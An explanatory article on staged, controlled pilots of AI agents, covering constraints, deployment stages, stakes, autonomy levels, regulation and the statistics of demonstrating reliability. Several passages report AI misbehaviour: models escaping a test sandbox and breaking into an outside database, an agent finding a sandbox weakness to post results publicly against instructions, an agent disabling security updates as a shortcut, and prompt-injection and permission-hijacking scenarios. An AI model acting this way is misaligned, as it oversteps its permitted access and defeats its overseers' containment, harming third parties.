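# Piloting AI agents on lower-stakes work before high-stakes use

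## What a controlled pilot of an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, a database or a messaging service. A controlled pilot is a trial of an agent on real work. The organisation running it decides beforehand who will use the agent, which tasks and permissions the agent gets and when the trial ends, then monitors and records what the agent does. The aim is to learn how the agent fails while failures still do little harm, and to give it more serious work only as evidence builds up.

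Governments now recommend working this way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, calls for phased deployment that starts with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, also advises gradual rollout.

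### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a $30 refund. A chatbot that only writes text can explain the returns policy, but an employee still has to find the order, decide whether the claim qualifies and send the money. An agent can look up the order, compare the delivery date with the policy, instruct the payment system to return $30, mark the order as refunded and email the customer. If the agent misreads the policy, it can send money that isn't owed without anyone else acting, whereas a chatbot's mistake does harm only if somebody acts on its reply.

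IMDA distinguishes two things a designer can adjust, and a pilot can restrict either one. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, given its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps. A refund agent that can read orders but cannot pay anyone has a small action-space, even if it plans freely.

### The constraints

A shop that pilots the refund agent might begin by giving it the current returns policy and the customer's own order history, and blocking its access to the open web. Restricting the agent to approved sources keeps outdated rules out of its decisions. It also reduces the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent still reads the customer's email, which could contain such instructions.

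Read-only access lets the agent look at records without changing them. Once the agent can make changes, a spending limit reduces the damage it can do. For example, the agent could pay refunds under $20 and leave larger ones to an employee. There should also be a daily limit on total payments, or a faulty agent could make a thousand payments of $19. IMDA advises organisations to build such limits into the surrounding software where they can. A payment system that rejects payments over the limit still works if the model ignores an instruction to stay within it.

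The pilot also needs a fixed group of users. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it gave them only to its own employees, whom it could train. It kept the assistants away from critical infrastructure and did not let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to other software. During that phase, GovTech built the central logging and vetted connections that a larger rollout would require. It planned to extend access next to developers in other agencies, then to outside contractors.

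Logs have to cover more than the agent's final answers. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue for recording the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, because many failures appear only there. For example, a refund agent might pay the right sum after consulting the wrong customer's order, and only the trajectory would reveal this fault, which will cost money later. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the agent should not be able to write to the logs.

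A stop rule specifies in advance what will pause the pilot, such as one payment to the wrong person or repeated attempts to open records outside the agent's remit. When the pilot reaches its end date, somebody has to decide whether the agent keeps its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate uses a hypothetical case to show what can happen without that decision. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow then gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments.

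### The stages

Pilots usually belong to a longer sequence. For the refund agent it might run as follows.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who supervises | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | Act on invented customers and test accounts | Developers review the runs | Developers' time |
| Shadow mode | Read real requests and record decisions that have no effect | Staff handle every case and compare results | No wrong refund, though real customer data could leak |
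| Human approval of each action | Prepare payments and replies | An employee accepts, edits or rejects each one | A wrong payment, if the employee misses the error |
| Limited independent action | Pay small refunds to some customers | Staff check samples and respond to alerts | Real losses, up to the cap |
| Wide release | Handle ordinary requests from all customers | Staff monitor, audit and take exceptions | Losses across many customers before anyone notices |

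Graduated autonomy means increasing an agent's independence and access in steps like these, and reducing them after failures. A gate is a condition, written in advance, that the agent must meet before it moves to the next stage.

Developers can run one case many times in a simulated environment, which matters because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a staged protocol for agents that produce maps from satellite images for disaster response. One of its measures captures this variation by estimating the probability that *k* separate runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* runs from all *n*. For an agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, the estimated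 probability that five runs all succeed is 126/252, or one half.

Shadow mode means running the agent on real cases without letting its decisions take effect, so that people can compare them with human decisions. The shop's staff answer the customer about the kettle as usual, and the agent's decision goes into a file. The advantage is that real requests are messier than invented ones. The comparison takes judgement, because when the agent and an employee disagree, the employee may be wrong. Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened next, such as whether the customer would have argued or sent a second photograph, because the customer never sees the agent's reply.

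With human approval, the agent's work takes effect only after a person approves it. The share of proposals that reviewers reject is then the natural measure of the agent's performance, provided they read the proposals. IMDA therefore advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly, and suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Once the agent starts to act alone, people can supervise it in two ways described in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents. In post-execution review, people inspect results after the agent has acted. With escalation triggers, the agent runs freely until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, then stops and waits for a person. Wide release keeps these controls but removes the limit on how many customers a fault can reach. If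 the model or tools change at that point, the agent is no longer the same one that passed the earlier stages, so IMDA recommends a fresh review for material changes.

The gates in the disaster-mapping protocol are examples of such conditions. After benchmark tests, the agent works through archived emergencies, and its maps must match those that human analysts delivered at the time, within the service's usual tolerance. It then runs in shadow mode during live emergencies, where it must agree with analysts consistently across different types of event. Next, its maps enter the service's normal quality checks, and reviewers must reject few of them over a set period. If it passes, it may act alone on minor sub-tasks, but it loses that permission if its performance drifts. Angelidis and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to the emergency service. They report that nobody had yet published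 a replay or shadow-mode study of such an agent, so the protocol is still a proposal.

Other schemes divide the sequence differently. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) draws on the history of driverless cars to describe four stages: assisted, collaborative, supervised, and fully autonomous under human governance. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for businesses, has five levels. The first is a sandbox, meaning a sealed test system, and a later one limits the agent to retrieving and summarising approved information. It has no separate level for shadow mode, and it advises most companies to begin with agents that either cannot act or need approval before every action. These schemes all increase the agent's autonomy in stages and call for evidence at each step. None of them is based on an experiment comparing staged deployment with the alternatives.

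### Stakes

The stakes of a task are how bad a mistake in it can be, which depends on the mistake's severity, reversibility and reach. Severity is how much the mistake harms those affected. A $30 overpayment is minor, but closing the wrong customer's account may be serious. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the mistake. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract, can also be hard to undo. Reach is the number of people a mistake affects.

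Consent is whether those people agreed to take part. It is not among IMDA's risk factors, but it matters because an agent's mistakes during a pilot can affect people who never agreed to the test. An employee who volunteers to test an agent has accepted some inconvenience, but a customer who wrote about a broken kettle or a voter who receives a message from a campaign's agent has not. A lower-stakes use, then, is one in which the worst plausible mistake is small, soon noticed and possible to undo.

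Stakes depend on the task, so one agent can handle work at several levels of stakes. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal IT help desk system with an agent that reads every incoming ticket. Before launch, staff scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the work. They rated about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, as minor and fully reversible. The agent resolves these with the user's confirmation but without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent takes no action on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases of live software.

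The systems connected to an agent can raise its stakes even if its task stays the same. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on that the organisation never vetted properly, uses the agent's standing permissions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Someone who assessed only the ticket sorting would have underestimated the deployment's stakes.

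Small errors can also add up. Suppose the refund agent overpays 2 per cent of claims by $15 each. In a pilot of 200 refunds, that makes four mistakes and costs $60. At 50,000 refunds a month, the same error rate costs $15,000 a month. Wrongful refusals may take longer to discover, because each customer loses too little to complain. Errors may also be concentrated in one type of case, since an agent that misreads a rule can mishandle every case it applies to, while an employee's misreading affects only the cases that employee handles.

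Errors also build up within a single task. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the standard calculation. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right would complete a 20-step task about 36 per cent of the time. Alenezi treats this as an upper bound, arguing that one mistake tends to cause others. That seems too strong, because the formula leaves out agents' ability to notice and repair their own mistakes, and because when failures cluster in a few hard cases, more of the other runs finish without error. The calculation is more useful as a warning against judging an agent by its single steps than as a forecast.

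### Levels of autonomy

The stages of a trial describe how far an organisation has come in testing an agent, but not how much the agent should do without its user, even after testing ends. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for that. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. Its example is a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since late 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same across the levels, and only the agent's design changes.

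At level 1, the user is an *operator* who plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator* who shares a plan with the agent, divides the work with it, and can edit or take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the research and asks the user for direction. The user can comment and request changes but may be unable to take over the work.

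Level 4 makes the user an *approver*. The agent works on its own and consults the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Level 5 makes the user an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits work with many minor decisions. They doubt that level 5 is worth the risk in most cases. Possible exceptions include sealed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

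They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a highly capable agent to ask before every action, or let a less capable one run unattended if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, yet it may work all day without supervision. A better model therefore does not by itself justify less supervision in a pilot, and a successful pilot need not lead toward level 5. The shop could release its refund agent to every customer and permanently require an employee to approve each payment.

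The separation is harder to maintain in measurement. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help, then with a user who only approves, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. But an agent that needs less help is, in large part, a more capable agent, so the test measures some of the capability that the definition was meant to exclude. The scale also doesn't measure stakes. Paying a $10 refund and moving a pension fund can both be level 4, so a pilot plan has to specify the task along with the level.

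### Origins

The idea of widening exposure in steps is much older than AI agents. Drug developers give a new medicine first to a few dozen people, mainly to learn about safety and dosage, then to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and then to hundreds or thousands in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators examine the results before allowing general sale, and monitoring continues afterwards. Software companies developed a faster version called the canary release. Engineers send a new version of a program to perhaps 1 per cent of users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and then extend or withdraw it. Participants in a drug trial agree to take part, but users in a canary release seldom know that they were chosen.

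The best-known early case in AI is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release, which came in four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse and gave outside researchers early access. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change its plan for the largest version, which is close to a gate, although it set no threshold. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence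 of misuse, and a survey by its partners at Cornell University found that readers rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI was also losing control over access to the model, since other researchers had already replicated it and one group had published its copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI lost control sooner in 2022, when it tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself and the model's weights leaked after 12 days. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas an organisation that pilots an agent on its own systems can withdraw the agent's permissions, though it cannot always undo what the agent did with them.

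## The case for starting with lower-stakes work

An agent's mistakes on small tasks do little harm, which is the obvious reason to start there. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such trials are also one way people will keep control of AI. They expect people to adopt AI gradually and stay in control, as they did with electricity.

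### Reliability in less critical work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less critical contexts before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. They are replying to the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the goal literally, seeks power to achieve it, and eventually turns the resources people need to survive into paperclips. They object that the story leaves out how the AI came to have so much power. A system that interprets commands too literally or lacks common sense would already have failed at less critical work.

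Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. An over-literal robot might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The argument for starting with lower-stakes work holds if the same fault appears in both small and large tasks. That is plausible for over-literalness. If a refund agent paid everyone who wrote the word "refund", people would notice within a morning. It is less plausible for faults that appear only once a system has more power, though Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive systems as an engineering problem that developers can address separately.

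They also claim that organisations already adopt technology in this order. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to test complex models under all the conditions in which they may be used. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand driving at each stage only as far as safety allowed. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

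But the essay also contains counterexamples. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently after too little testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. So careful adoption depends on somebody enforcing it, and their argument is more convincing as advice than as a prediction. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe their view as both. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become capable of recursive self-improvement.

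Professions that do high-stakes work can still start with their less critical tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. Many doctors who use AI use it for tasks like transcribing dictated notes, so a hospital can gain experience with that kind of work long before it considers letting an agent influence treatment.

Supporters of pilots tend to claim three benefits together: a pilot limits damage, yields information that no laboratory test gives, and produces a record that others can inspect. Each benefit depends on different conditions, and a pilot can deliver one without the others.

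### Limiting the damage

Suppose the shop's refund agent fails in 1 per cent of cases and each failure costs $50. The expected loss is $500 over a pilot of 1,000 cases and $50,000 over 100,000 cases.

The shop benefits from the pilot if it learns something in time to act on it. If it releases the same agent unchanged afterward, it saves none of the $49,500. But if, for example, the pilot exposes a fault and repairing it halves the failure rate, the shop saves about $25,000 over the next 100,000 cases. The shop also has to pay for supervision. If checking each case takes $2 of an employee's time, the checks cost $2,000, which is four times the expected losses during the pilot.

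Those figures are averages, and limits matter most when something goes badly wrong. Say the pilot lasts 20 working days, with 50 cases a day, and the agent starts reading $30.00 as $3,000 in every case. With no limits, it could overpay by almost $3 million. If the payment system rejects any payment above $50, the agent can pay out at most $50,000 across the 1,000 cases.

A stop rule reduces the worst-case loss further. If staff check each day's payments that evening and suspend the agent when they find three wrong ones, the shop can lose at most one day's payments, or $2,500 (50 × $50). If they check only at the end of each week, it can lose $12,500. The worst-case loss is the cap multiplied by the number of payments the agent can make before somebody stops it. At full scale, with 5,000 cases a day, the same cap and evening check would allow a loss of $250,000.

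The shop has to choose the threshold with the expected failure rate in mind. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of cases will make about ten mistakes in the pilot, so a rule that stops it after five mistakes in total would almost certainly halt an agent that is working as expected. If failures are independent, a rule that pauses the agent after three mistakes in one day would take effect on about 1.4 per cent of days, which gives a 24 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary pause over 20 days. Raising the threshold to four reduces that chance to about 3 per cent. The $2,500 worst case stays the same, because staff don't look until the evening.

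All these calculations assume that the limits hold and that they cover the harm in question. A cap on payments doesn't stop an agent from emailing one customer's address to another. A trial can also harm outsiders even when its organisers consider it contained. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such failures to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not aboard.

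The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise when organisations deploy it, rather than when developers build it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the containment by trying to break out.

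### Learning what laboratory tests miss

Test designers can include only the situations they think of. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. A hospital that had first run the tool in shadow mode would probably have discovered the missed cases before anyone relied on the alerts.

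High test scores can also be poor evidence of how well a model does real work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of test takers on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge, and lawyers also need skills that are much harder to measure with a standard exam. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions.

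In a more recent example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of an agent that could work alone for very long periods. During one evaluation, the agent was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as the public benchmark's instructions asked. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour because they were designed for shorter tasks.

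OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

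This is close to what supporters of pilots hope for, although it did have outside effects. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries.

The episode also suggests that the phrase "information no laboratory test gives" is slightly too strong. OpenAI could write laboratory tests for the failures once limited use had shown which tests were needed.

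A pilot provides that knowledge only if its cases resemble the later work. If the shop runs its pilot in June, the agent won't face the rush of returns after Christmas. Somebody also has to recognise the agent's failures, which is difficult if its wrong answers look reasonable. And a rare failure may not occur at all in a small pilot.

### Leaving a record

The people who run a pilot usually want it to succeed, so others have reason not to rely on their account alone. A record of the pilot lets a finance director, a regulator or another department check what the agent did and decide whether the evidence justifies giving it more work.

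A good record also includes successes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it contains only the failures that journalists heard about and found interesting. Ten reported failures could come from a dangerous agent or from one that handled a million other cases well. A pilot can count every case, so the people running it can calculate a failure rate.

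For a pilot to work, the organisation must decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results, keep the failures in the record, and let someone outside the team read that record. It must also gather new evidence if the model or tools change. OpenAI's account of its long-running model only partly meets these conditions. The company published embarrassing details that outsiders could not have found alone, but it chose which incidents to describe. It also did not say how many sessions the model had run, so readers cannot calculate how often it misbehaved.

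### The five-country guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries published guidance on AI agents. Much of it is about attackers, but the agencies also worry about agents that misunderstand their goals or find harmful shortcuts. For instance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies recommend granting autonomy in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to remove some of its access.

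As well as recommending a phased rollout, the agencies state that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never grant it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A hospital that followed only the advice about phases could start an agent on password resets and have it updating medical records a year later. If it also followed the limit on present use, it could reduce its supervision of the password resets, but it would keep the agent away from medical records however well the resets went.

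To enforce that separation, the agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on higher-risk ones on its own. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or eliminating the task may be safer.

The agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They give no date or test for maturity, so an organisation cannot tell when the restriction should end. Some organisations have probably exceeded the restriction already. The agencies observe that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which suggests that organisations do not naturally keep new systems away from consequential work.

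### Iterative deployment

OpenAI defends a related idea, iterative deployment, which means putting increasingly capable AI systems into use and learning from each before releasing the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities) to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to treat existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it sees learning from the current one as the way to make the next one safe.

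On this view, deployment helps safety because developers see how people actually use and misuse a system, and society gets time to adapt before a stronger system arrives. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It might restrict those models to constrained environments or trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

OpenAI restated its case for iterative deployment in April 2026. In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman argues that society needs to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, and that this takes time (Altman, 2026). He adds that OpenAI also has to make the systems themselves safe, so iterative deployment is not meant to be its only safety strategy. He writes that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as it gains evidence.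 He now considers the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

The case for starting with lower-stakes work depends on each system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. For example, its long-running model was more persistent than earlier models, which led to failures that tests for those models had missed. OpenAI caught these failures by restricting who could use the new model, so experience with the earlier ones was not enough.

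Iterative deployment also differs from starting with lower-stakes work because it orders releases by model capability and leaves users to choose most of the tasks. On the day a new model comes out, one person may ask it for a birthday poem and another may let it manage their savings. OpenAI (2024) told the US government in a comment that it had released GPT-3 through an online service partly because it could then adjust access if harmful uses appeared. That lets the company respond to harm, but it doesn't keep the first uses low-stakes. Another reason OpenAI gave was that selling access helps pay for its research, so the company has a commercial interest in believing that deployment improves safety.

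The procedure OpenAI described in November 2026 is more like a sequence of controlled pilots. Models are used first in sandboxed research, then by employees for practical work, and then by outside users. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. The company also reported that it had held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Rules that make room for pilots

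Legislators and regulators have begun to write pilots into their rules, but they differ on what a pilot should be allowed to do. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. OMB requires minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use could have significant effects. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists these practices as testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and public accountability. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied.

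The memorandum's appendix lets agencies run pilots without meeting all of these requirements. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must track it. Where possible, agencies should notify the people involved and let them opt in or out. Agencies should still follow the minimum practices as far as practicable.

These conditions limit a pilot's size more than its stakes. An agency could test a system that helps decide disability claims with only a few hundred claimants, but a wrong refusal would be as serious for the person refused as it would be after full release.

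OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to include the pilots in their public inventories of AI uses, alongside systems that are in development, fully deployed or retired. It still refers agencies to M-25-21 for an explanation of what a pilot is.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter conditions. Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The national authority must first approve the provider's testing plan. Testing can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules directly address consent and reversibility, which keeping a pilot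 small does not ensure. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 60 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems and allowing real-world testing for more of them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing. Firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers or in live markets get access to regulators and technical specialists while they test it. They remain responsible for complying with the FCA's existing rules. The first group joined in late 2025, and the FCA planned for a second to begin testing in April 2026.

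## The objection that small trials cannot show high reliability

The American and European rules limit how large or how long a pilot can be, but neither specifies how many faultless cases would show that an agent is reliable. Engineers who work on safety-critical software have studied that problem for decades, and their findings suggest that a clean pilot is weak grounds for moving an agent to higher-stakes work. A few hundred cases can show that an agent doesn't fail often, but they provide almost no information about failures that happen once in 100,000 cases, which may be the ones that matter in high-stakes work.

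### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability *p* in every case, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The probability that it completes *n* cases without failing is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance, set that expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

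When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of *n* trials would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the clean run alone.

After 250 refunds without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 per cent. After 1,250, it is 0.24 per cent, which at 50,000 refunds a month would still allow 120 failures a month. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 refunds without a failure, or six months of its full workload. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

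The same formula gives the chance that a pilot will miss a fault altogether.

| True failure rate | Chance that 250 cases show no failure | Chance that 1,250 cases show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99% |

So a pilot of 250 cases is likely to expose a fault that affects one case in 100, but very unlikely to expose one that affects one in 10,000. The calculation works for any agent whose cases people can count and check, such as the one that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. It also applies separately to each kind of failure. If the refund agent makes a dozen small arithmetic mistakes in 1,250 cases but never reveals a customer's address, the upper bound on the rate of address leaks is still 0.24 per cent.

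Real pilots usually provide less evidence than the formula suggests, because their cases are not independent. If 200 of the 250 customers complain about the same batch of cracked kettles, those 200 cases mostly test the agent on one problem.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the objection its classic form in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were writing about requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even under that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft could have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

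They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If an observer with no prior information watches a system run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand faultless hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion faultless hours would require observing a billion first. For the shop, 250 clean refunds give an even chance that the next 250 will be clean, and a 95 per cent chance only for the next 13. The same assumptions give a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which agrees with the rule of three.

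Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that testers needed almost 12 times as much running time to make the average interval between failures 3.6 times longer. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the faults that remain tend to cause failures rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite an earlier study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

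Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached much the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average to see a failure, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

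Butler and Finelli allowed that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run each one quickly. At a tenth of a second per input, testing would take about 32 years for a system that handles one input an hour and 16 days for a system that handles one a month. An agent that approves a few large contracts a month is closer to the second system than to a flight computer. But Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody must determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle if the answer is a 40-page contract review.

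In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar statistics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

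That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 518 years. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, calculated that a larger fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a developer with 100,000 cars on the road has already released the product, so the statistical proof comes too late to inform the decision to release it, as with the road records of driverless cars.

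Kalra and Paddock suggested that pilots may still be an essential step before widespread use, because no other method would remove the uncertainty either. They also found that less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. Showing that driverless cars have no more reported crashes than human drivers would take only 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about a month for the fleet of 100. The objection therefore applies mainly to rare and severe harms. A shop that can tolerate one wrong $20 refund in 400 could get adequate evidence from 1,250 clean cases, but no pilot that a hospital could realistically run would show that fatal dosing errors occur no more than once in ten million cases.

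### Longer tasks and repeated runs

More serious work often involves longer tasks, which further weakens a pilot's evidence. An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right would complete about 77 per cent of 5-step tasks but, by Alenezi's calculation, only 36 per cent of 20-step ones. Suppose the refund agent completes 99 per cent of its 5-step tasks in a pilot, and the shop then gives it insurance claims that take 20 steps. If the steps are no harder, it should complete about 96 per cent of the claims (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96), so its failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent even though the agent hasn't changed. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes will do better.

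If errors at each step are independent, an agent needs to get 99.95 per cent of steps right to complete 99 per cent of 20-step tasks. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 6,000 steps without an error, or 300 complete tasks. Completing 300 tasks without a failure would support the same 99 per cent figure without assuming independence, so it makes more sense to count whole tasks.

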